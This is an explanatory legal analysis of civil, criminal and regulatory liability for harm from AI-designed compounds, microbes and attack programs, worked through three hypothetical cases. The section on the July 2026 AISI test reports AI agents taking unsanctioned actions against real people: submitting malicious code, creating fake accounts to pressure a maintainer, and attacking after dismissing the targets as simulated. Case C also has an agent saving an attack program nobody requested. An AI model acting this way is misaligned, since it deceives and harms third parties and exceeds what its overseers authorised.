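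According to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025), everyone in the state is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. To win a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to prove four things.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. A company that grows live microbes owes it to people who live nearby.
2. **Breach.** The defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, for example by skipping an inspection.
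3. **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result, not a freak one.
4. **Damage.** The injured person suffered a loss that the law compensates. A near miss is not enough.

Product liability is usually strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three kinds of claim in American law: dangerous design, manufacturing mistakes and missing warnings. It also quotes the California Supreme Court, which said the purpose of strict liability was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries instead of the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

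A harmful product designed by an AI system would usually have a design defect, because the factory made what the design specified. The manufacturer is liable for that defect whether the design came from its own staff, another company or an AI system.

| What the defendant did | What could be negligent | When product liability could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the AI system | Releasing it without reasonable tests, limits or warnings | If the system is a product and is defective |
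| Put the system to work | Choosing an unsuitable system or not checking its output | Rarely, unless the defendant also supplied or substantially changed the system |
| Made the object | Building an unfamiliar design without testing it | If the object is defective and the defendant supplied it to others |
| Stored or released the object | Poor containment, poor security or a careless shipment | If the defendant supplied a defective object |

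Someone who only had the idea for a design has done none of these things. In Case A, a negligence claim would be about the drug company sending out an untested sample, not about who conceived the compound.

### Blaming the AI system

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

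*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, gives examples in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The bill's wording is much broader and would cover a system that designs molecules or microbes. A drug company could therefore tell the US patent office that no human had conceived its compound, and lose the patent, without gaining a defence against an injured technician.

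AB 316 removes a defense but does not make anyone liable. The technician would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

Under AB 316, a developer cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the system chose the design, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have expected such a design. Both arguments may rest on the same facts, so the law's value will depend on how strictly judges separate them. But the second argument becomes less convincing each time a similar system produces something dangerous, because it depends on what people should have known.

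### The new European rules

The European Union addresses autonomous behaviour through strict liability for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies first supply or use commercially after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

Software is a product under the Directive, even if customers only use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One of the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. AB 316 only prevents defendants from blaming the system,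 whereas a European claimant who proves a defect does not have to prove carelessness.

Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult, so the Directive makes it easier for claimants. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

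Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. The patient in Case C could claim for lasting harm if a defective product caused it, but the hospital could not recover the cost of four days without computers.

In Case A, the compound could be a product even if the drug company gave the sample away, because the Directive covers free supply in the course of business. The technician might have more trouble showing a defect, because laboratory workers expect some experimental compounds to be hazardous. However, they also expect a supplier to tell them what it has not tested.

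The Directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, and five countries had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

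The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought national governments were unlikely to agree.

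*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act does regulate AI companies, but a regulator's fine does not compensate an injured person.

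### Is a biological design file a product?

The Directive does not count information or the mere source code of a program as a product. This is a problem for anyone injured by a design, because a design is only information until somebody builds it.

The Directive makes an exception for a digital manufacturing file, which is a digital version of a physical object or a template for one. The file must hold the working information that lets automatically controlled equipment, such as a lathe or a 3D printer, make the object. A company that supplies a defective computer-aided design file can be liable for the file if an object printed from it injures someone.

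The microbe in Case B presumably began as a file containing a genetic sequence. Machines can make DNA automatically from such a file, so it looks like a template for a physical object. The Directive lists machines only as examples, so a DNA synthesiser could also count. The Directive expressly covers ordinary design files for 3D printers, which the printer's software has to convert into commands. This weakens an objection a defendant might raise, that a sequence is just data because the synthesiser's software has to convert it in the same way.

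The argument works better for DNA than for a living microbe. If the contractor's staff had to do skilled work by hand to get from the DNA to the microbe, the file did not enable machines to produce the microbe, though it might in a fully automated laboratory. The same test would distinguish a molecular structure printed in a report, which is information, from a file that makes automated equipment produce the molecule.

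A court would also have to decide whether a file is defective if it accurately describes a dangerous organism. It probably is if the organism was supposed to be safe, because the file's accuracy does not make the organism less dangerous. The Directive would cover only files that somebody develops or supplies commercially, so a university scientist who posts a sequence in a free public database would normally not be liable. No court appears to have decided whether a biological design can be a digital manufacturing file.

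### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become addicted to Character A.I., an app for talking to AI-generated characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed.

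Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* says the judge treated the app as a product if the defect was in its design and not in the "ideas or expressions" it contained. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says, more cautiously, that the ruling left the product question open. The parties settled before a court ruled on the merits.

The distinction between an app and its ideas matters for dangerous designs. If an AI system produces a hazardous molecule, its developer can argue that the claim is about an idea. The claimant would do better to base the claim on the system itself, for example because it did not screen its designs for known hazards. Under the approach in *Garcia*, that claim has a reasonable chance of being treated as a claim about a product.

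Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes American courts as extending this attention to design features beyond social media to AI systems. OpenAI resists the trend. In a group of Californian cases, it described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. Product liability does not normally cover services, so if a court accepted this description, claimants would have to rely on negligence and other claims.

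OpenAI has raised a similar defence in Florida, where people have sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information.

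### When a criminal uses the design

OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's response that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

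A newer lawsuit may be more relevant to AI-generated designs. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a woman in North Carolina murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to describe the output as factual information anyone could have looked up, because a plan written for one user is more like a newly designed molecule than an encyclopedia entry.

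A later crime does not automatically excuse earlier carelessness. American courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable and whether the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In Case C, this approach favours a claim against the security firm. The firm knows better than most companies that criminals want working attack programs, and it left one in a shared folder for months. The AI company is less directly connected to the crime, though it should perhaps have stopped its agent from saving an attack program that nobody had requested.

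Under the European Directive, a third party's act, such as exploiting a security weakness, does not reduce a company's liability if its product was defective. The patient could therefore have a claim against the maker of the hospital's software if a weakness in it let the criminal in. A claim over the attack program is less promising, because the security firm never supplied the program to anyone and the program did what it was built to do. The Directive also describes reasonably foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not fit an attack on a hospital.

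Attacks by AI agents have prompted proposals for new legislation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when somebody misuses them. They think this would encourage companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc notes that he raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Both proposals would assign liability to whoever makes or uses a capable system without requiring a court to work out who designed the attack.

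### Whom the woman in Case B can sue

In Case B, an AI-designed microbe escapes from a contractor's premises and makes a woman ill. Her best claim is for negligence against the contractor, which built the microbe and was supposed to contain it. The contractor clearly owed its neighbours a duty of reasonable care. If it ignored a warning light or skipped maintenance, she could probably prove that it breached that duty.

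She would then have to show that this microbe caused her illness. Because the design is confidential, she would probably need a court to order the contractor to hand over its records and a sample.

The contractor would have a weak defense if it claimed that nobody could have expected a microbe for protecting crops to hurt people, especially one that no human had designed. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Illness is an obvious risk when an untested microbe escapes, and the contractor presumably bought containment equipment for that reason.

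If the contractor was careful and the equipment failed because of a hidden flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, the woman could have a product liability claim against the equipment's manufacturer, which may have had no contact with AI. In some countries she might not need that claim, because an operator is strictly liable for damage caused by the properties of a genetically engineered organism. The Directive leaves such national rules in place.

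The Directive itself would not help her much against the contractor. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither supplied the product nor put it into service, and the microbe escaped before anyone had sold or used it. Her lawyers could argue that the contractor put the sequence file into service when it first used the file to make DNA. This argument would succeed only if the file is a product, which is doubtful.

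The result would be different if the agricultural company had sold the microbe to farmers before it made her ill. Under the Directive, a company that has a product designed or manufactured by somebody else counts as a manufacturer, so the agricultural company would be strictly liable for a defect even though its own staff had designed and built nothing. Owens-Illinois, by contrast, did not make the fire doors and had only licensed a patent on them.

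The agricultural company could then try the development-risk defence, which would require it to prove that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company that skipped an available test cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. Better AI tools for predicting hazards could make the defence harder to prove by making more defects discoverable. Countries can also restrict the defence. Reed Smith notes that Germany has an exception for genetically engineered products.

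On the original facts, the agricultural company is in a stronger position. A business that hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for the contractor's carelessness. Exceptions include cases where the business knew the contractor was unsafe and, in some places, where the work was especially dangerous. AB 316 might not apply to the company, because the company did not develop or use the model itself. This makes little difference, since blaming the model would not answer a claim that the company had hired the wrong contractor.

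The research institute that published the model is even harder to sue. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The institute might lose this protection if it charged for the model, or if its licence was too restrictive for the model to be really open-source. In negligence, the woman would have to show that reasonable tests or limits would have prevented this design. The institute would point out that the contractor decided what to make, made it and let it escape. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her get evidence about the model from the institute, but would not have strengthened the weak causal link.

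The contractor's scientist, who used the model, is unlikely to pay anything, because asking for a microbe that protects crops is not careless by itself. If the scientist had ignored a warning in the model's output, the woman could sue both the scientist and the contractor. She would normally pursue the contractor, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work and have more money.

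### A gap in law, in proof or in blame?

Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough, and the makers and operators of learning machines cannot. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm they do.

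This argument is most convincing about moral blame. If the institute tested its model thoroughly and the scientist made a sensible request, it seems unfair to blame either for a hazard neither could have predicted. The argument is less convincing about the law, because strict liability was meant for cases where someone should pay despite having done nothing wrong.

There can still be a legal gap when negligence is the only available claim and everybody was careful. The woman in Case B would have to bear the loss herself if the contractor had maintained its equipment properly, the equipment was not defective, and her country had no strict liability for engineered organisms. The same could happen with a human-designed microbe, so AI did not create this gap, though it may make such cases more common.

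Even when somebody was careless, the injured person often cannot prove it, because the software company has the logs and the contractor has the laboratory records. Disclosure orders and presumptions address this problem directly, while naming an inventor only identifies one more person to ask for evidence.

Mukherjee and Chang warn about a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term, pointed out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral one protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

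The scientist in Case B could easily become that person. The risk of being sued is smaller than it sounds, because injured people prefer to sue employers. An employee is more likely to face dismissal, professional discipline or bad publicity. If the agricultural company had patented the microbe and named the scientist as inventor, journalists would have had the scientist's name to print, even if the scientist had nothing to do with the failed equipment.

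### When the liable company cannot pay

Suppose the microbe in Case B makes 40 people ill, each with losses of €500,000, and a court orders the contractor to pay them all. The contractor owes them €20 million but has only €2 million left after repaying its bank. These figures are invented, but small companies often do work that could cause far more damage than they could pay for.

| Money available | Each person receives | Each person's unpaid loss |
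|---|---|---|
| Contractor's assets only: €2 million | €50,000 | €450,000 |
| Assets plus a €6 million insurance policy: €8 million | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Assets plus a €20 million insurance policy: €22 million | €500,000 | None |
| Assets plus an agricultural company that is also liable and has €100 million | €500,000 | None |

In the first row, a company is legally responsible, but 90% of the loss is still unpaid. A second liable company can therefore be as valuable to victims as insurance. When several companies are liable for the same damage under the European Directive, a claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Adding an individual inventor as a defendant would achieve very little, because few scientists could pay €18 million.

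A company with little to lose also has less reason to be careful. If better containment equipment would cost €300,000 and reduce the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.04 × €20 million = €800,000, so it is worth buying. But an uninsured contractor can lose only its €2 million, so the equipment would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.04 × €2 million = €80,000, and it would save money by not buying it.

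An insurer that covered the full €20 million would save an expected €800,000 if contractors used the better equipment, so it could insist that they install it or offer a lower premium to those that do. This works only if the insurer checks that they have done so. Otherwise insurance can make the problem worse, because the contractor no longer risks even its own €2 million.

Under the Directive, companies cannot limit their liability to injured people by contract, and national law cannot cap it. But the Directive does not require companies to buy insurance. If the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, countries may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money, but they do not have to.

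Existing insurance policies may not cover the new liabilities. Reed Smith advises companies to check their cover and exclusions against the Directive, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German trade press release, warns insurance brokers that the new law could leave gaps in businesses' cover. A policy that excluded genetically engineered organisms would put the contractor's neighbours back in the first row of the table. Insurers may well want such exclusions because they normally base premiums on past claims, and a new AI-designed organism has no claims history.

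## Criminal offences and safety duties for dangerous designs

Prosecutors can charge people who could not afford to pay damages. For the most serious weapons offences, they can bring charges without an injured victim or an inventor. But they usually have to prove what a particular person knew or wanted, which is difficult when an AI system originated the design and no human intended it.

### What the defendant knew or wanted

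The mental element of an offence is the state of mind a person must have to be guilty of it. People act intentionally when they mean to bring about a result, knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts, and recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Someone who fails to notice an obvious risk is only negligent, which is rarely enough for a serious crime.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Harold Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Staples said he did not know. By the same reasoning, a chemist who keeps an AI-designed compound without realising that it is highly toxic does not knowingly keep a toxic chemical. But not knowing about the chemical weapons law would not excuse a chemist who understood the danger.

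American courts treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this test of "willful blindness" in a 2011 patent dispute, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, borrowing it from criminal law. Merely failing to read a file does not meet this test.

The AI system's output cannot supply the missing state of mind, because criminal statutes punish persons. The computer crime section of the U.S. Code defines "person" to include companies, universities and government bodies, and does not mention software. An American company can be guilty of an offence that an employee commits at work at least partly for the company's benefit, but some human normally has to have the guilty state of mind.

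None of this helps people who use an AI system to commit a crime on purpose. A poisoner who asks for a new toxin, makes it and kills someone with it has the intent required for murder, even though the idea for the molecule came from the system.

### Weapons offences

The table compares four federal offences with British or EU rules.

| US offence | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | British or EU counterpart |
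|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developing, making, acquiring, transferring or keeping a biological agent or toxin | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Biological Weapons Act 1974 |
| Chemical weapons | Developing, making, owning, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone to | Knowledge. Whether a chemical is a weapon depends on its intended purpose. | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
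| Weapons instructions | Teaching or distributing how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | Terrorism Act 2000; EU Directive 2017/541 |
| Computer damage | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knowledge of the sending, and intent to damage | Computer Misuse Act 1990; EU Directive 2013/40 |

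The biological offence carries up to life imprisonment. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022) also set a maximum of ten years in prison for the lesser offence of knowingly possessing an agent or toxin whose type or quantity has no reasonable peaceful justification. Prosecutors need not prove that the owner planned an attack. The British Act similarly bans agents of a type and in a quantity that peaceful purposes cannot justify.

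Another section of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly engineer or synthesise the smallpox virus, or a close derivative of it, without government authority, even without a hostile purpose. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison. A scientist acting only out of curiosity could be guilty, whether the design came from a colleague or an AI system.

These offences apply less clearly to a design that exists only on a computer. Someone who has only the file does not possess a biological agent. A person who designs a pathogen and intends to build it as a weapon may already be developing the weapon, or attempting to. Without evidence of that purpose, a prosecutor would have little more than a sequence that someone could also have wanted for vaccine research.

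In Case B, the contractor's staff knowingly developed a microbe, but to protect crops, so they committed no weapons offence when it escaped. Their position would be weaker if they learned that the microbe made people ill and kept growing large quantities of it for no good reason, because the lesser offence depends on whether a peaceful purpose still justifies their having it in that quantity.

The chemical weapons law depends even more on purpose. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition applies "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so it includes chemicals designed by an AI system. But a toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or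 research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

The compound in Case A permanently damaged a technician's lungs, so it probably counts as a toxic chemical. It is not a chemical weapon, because the drug company meant it to treat a disease. If a manager later sold the leftover stock to somebody who wanted to poison people, that stock would become a chemical weapon, and the manager would be guilty if they knew of the plan. The chemist named on the patent would be guilty only if they had knowingly helped.

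A court can impose a prison sentence of any number of years, or death or life imprisonment if somebody dies. The government can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and needs to show only that the violation probably happened. It can also ask a court to stop preparations before anyone is hurt. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, because it did not think Congress had meant to turn ordinary local assaults into chemical weapons cases.

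The British Act gives people who come across a chemical weapon a reason to report it. They have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was, or if they took all reasonable steps to tell the authorities as soon as they could after finding out. EU countries have their own offences, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalise the activities it bans.

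### Instructions for weapons

An AI system might explain how to make a weapon that no one builds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the U.S. Code forbids teaching or distributing such information only if the person sharing it intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

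A developer whose chatbot explains a weapon to a user does not commit this offence if none of its staff wanted or knew of an attack. But if an employee reads messages in which the user announces an attack, and the company knowingly continues to give that user instructions, its staff can no longer say they did not know what the user intended. A company that reads few conversations will rarely learn of such plans, so this offence gives developers no reason to monitor their users.

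British law is stricter, because under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 a person can be guilty of collecting or keeping information likely to be useful to a terrorist even if they have no terrorist purpose. They must know what kind of information they have, and a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, is a defence. Someone who saves a chatbot's weapon instructions out of morbid curiosity could commit an offence in Britain but not under the American rule. The EU's terrorism directive is closer to the American approach, because its training offence requires the instructor to know that the skills are for terrorism.

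### Computer offences and attack programs

American computer crime law mostly covers attacks rather than the tools used in them. Under the main damage offence, the defendant must have knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command and intentionally caused damage as a result, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*. A separate offence covers people who intentionally break into a computer and recklessly damage it. Neither offence covers someone who only writes or keeps an attack program.

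In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. An EU directive requires member states to punish people who produce or distribute attack tools, but only if they intend the tools to be used for crime.

The word "makes" is the closest any of these offences comes to authorship. A defendant would rarely gain much by arguing that an AI system, rather than the person who ran it, made the program. Someone who deliberately gets a system to write an attack program has a weak claim not to have made it, and a prosecutor could charge them with supplying it instead.

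### The analyst in Case C

In Case C, the criminal who attacked the hospital is clearly guilty of the damage offence. The maximum sentence is 10 years when an attack impairs medical care, and 20 when the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury. A person who disables a hospital's computers would almost certainly realise that patients might suffer. It would not matter that an AI agent had written the program for someone else.

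The analyst had asked only for an assessment of a client's defences, and the agent left the program in a shared folder. There is no plausible offence before the analyst learns what the program does. The analyst did not know the program existed, so they did not knowingly transmit it or intend any damage. The client had also hired the firm to look for weaknesses, and if the agent went further than the client had agreed to, the analyst did not know that either.

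**After the analyst opens the program and understands it**, their position depends on what they do next.

- They delete it, or lock it away for use in authorised tests. Neither is a crime.
- They leave it in the shared folder and forget about it. This is careless, and a court hearing a claim for damages would be interested, but it is probably still not a computer crime in the United States or Britain. The American recklessness offence applies to people who break into a computer, and the analyst has not broken into one.
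- They send it to an acquaintance who they think will probably use it to break into a company. In Britain, that belief is enough. An American prosecutor would normally have to show that the analyst meant to help with the crime.

An analyst who suspected what the file was and deliberately left it unopened might count as knowing what it was, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the analyst supplied the program or helped with an attack.

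The second possibility is closest to what happened in Case C. U.S. federal law regulates people who keep explosives but has no comparable rules for people who keep attack programs. The section of the U.S. Code that bans weapons instructions also makes it unlawful to store explosives in breach of safety regulations. Anyone who learns that explosives have been stolen from their stock must tell the authorities within 24 hours. When a company buys explosives, the seller must record the name, date of birth and address of the person who arranged the purchase.

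European law partly fills the gap. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security requires many firms that provide security services to report significant incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. If the firm in Case C was based in an EU country and discovered the theft, it might have to report it. The duty would arise from the firm's business, so it would also apply if an employee had written the program.

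### Duties that someone holds in advance

Criminal law rarely applies to people who neither knew about a danger nor wanted it. Safety regulation can apply to them because it requires a named organisation or official to act before anyone is hurt. As of December 2026, the main rules are at very different stages.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger and deadline | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
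|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incident: report "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
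| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incident: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident: early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Partly. Reporting began in September 2026, and the penalty rules apply from December 2027. |
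| US select agent rules | Registered laboratories and their responsible officials | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin: immediately, with a written report in seven days | $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations, before inflation; prison for some breaches | Yes |
| US DNA synthesis screening framework | DNA sellers, and laboratories with federal funding that buy from them | Before the seller fills an order | Loss of federal funding | Unsettled. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it. |

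The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. A developer that skips the tests breaks the law even if the model causes no harm. The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident, but a voluntary code of practice suggests two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

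SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

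In Case C, if the criminal got into the hospital through a flaw in a commercial program, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company that made the program to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The security firm has no such duty under the Act, because it did not sell the flawed program and never put the attack program on the market.

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens in the United States must name a person as their responsible official, and this rule is much better suited to preventing harm than the human-inventor requirement. The official must pass a government security check, be physically present at the laboratory and have the authority to act on its behalf. The official makes sure that the laboratory follows the rules and reports releases, but does not need to know who conceived a particular organism. As with an engineer's seal, the person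 appointed has the power to stop unsafe work.

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. So does anyone who transfers one to a person they have "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. A supplier who never asked can therefore be guilty without knowing that the recipient was unregistered, which is unusual among these offences.

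The select agent rules are limited because they depend largely on a list of known pathogens and toxins. The crop microbe in Case B is probably not on the list, so the contractor would not need to appoint a responsible official. General rules on engineered organisms may still apply. In the EU, an organisation that works with engineered microbes in containment must assess the risks beforehand and tell the authorities immediately about any accident. The contractor would have these duties whether a person or an AI had designed the microbe.

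DNA sellers have a chance to stop a dangerous biological design before it becomes a physical object. Under the US framework, they check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. This comparison is least reliable for a design unlike anything known. The framework has only ever been a condition of federal research funding, so it has never bound private companies that take no federal money. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a draft Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU.

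### The July 2026 test

A test in July 2026 raised several of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which was its normal practice. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

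In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to, and mistakes in some task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

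Anthropic's first response was more general, telling Axios that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company later attributed the incident to failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that the actions had "impacted real people and organizations". The company called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

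Probably nobody could be guilty of an offence. The British offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness, but the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. AISI says its staff did not know what the agents were doing until the alert. An attempt requires intent, and AISI's staff had none. Anthropic's staff were not running the test.

Evidence about the model complicates this conclusion. AISI's researchers later replayed the scenario in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Such an answer from a human defendant would be strong evidence of knowledge, but a prosecutor can't use the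 model's answer to show what anyone at AISI knew. This is therefore a real responsibility gap in criminal law, although in this case it left no injured person without justice.

The gap should narrow as evidence accumulates. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Later that month, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had behaved similarly in a full simulation, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anyone who now gives a capable agent the same freedom would struggle to claim that the risk never occurred to them. That would make recklessness easier to prove, but not the knowledge or intent that the main computer offences also require.

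None of the AI safety rules in the table appears to have required anyone to report the incident. AISI does not develop frontier models. Anthropic does, but nobody had died or been injured, and the model had deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The maintainer's refusal kept the attack out of the project's software, so there was no exploited vulnerability of the kind the Cyber Resilience Act covers.

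AISI nevertheless notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by the four other incidents. These were responsible decisions, but a less careful organisation could have kept quiet. The Record reports that such disclosures have raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

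Authorship of the code did not affect anything that followed. AISI had records of which model had produced the code and who was running it. Under Britain's copyright rule for computer-generated works, AISI or one of its staff might well count as the author, because they had made the arrangements for the test. That would give them a possible copyright in the malicious code, but it would not make them guilty of an offence. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing who had written it.

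### Designs that no rule covers

Most of the AI incident rules apply only after serious harm, or something close to it. Nobody in Case A or Case C would have had to report the design itself when the system produced it. A company that discovers its AI system has written a working attack program, or proposed a highly toxic compound, can usually keep the design without reporting it. The American duty to report inventions useful in nuclear technology is an exception, and Congress has passed no equivalent for chemical, biological or cyber designs. Secrecy orders do not fill the gap, because they apply only to patent applications.

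A general duty to report dangerous designs would have drawbacks. Drug companies generate toxic candidates every day, and security firms write attack programs for legitimate tests. A regulator that received all of them would struggle to find the few that mattered, and would hold a collection that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. A narrower duty might work better, perhaps covering designs that a company has tested and found unusually dangerous, or the theft of such a design.

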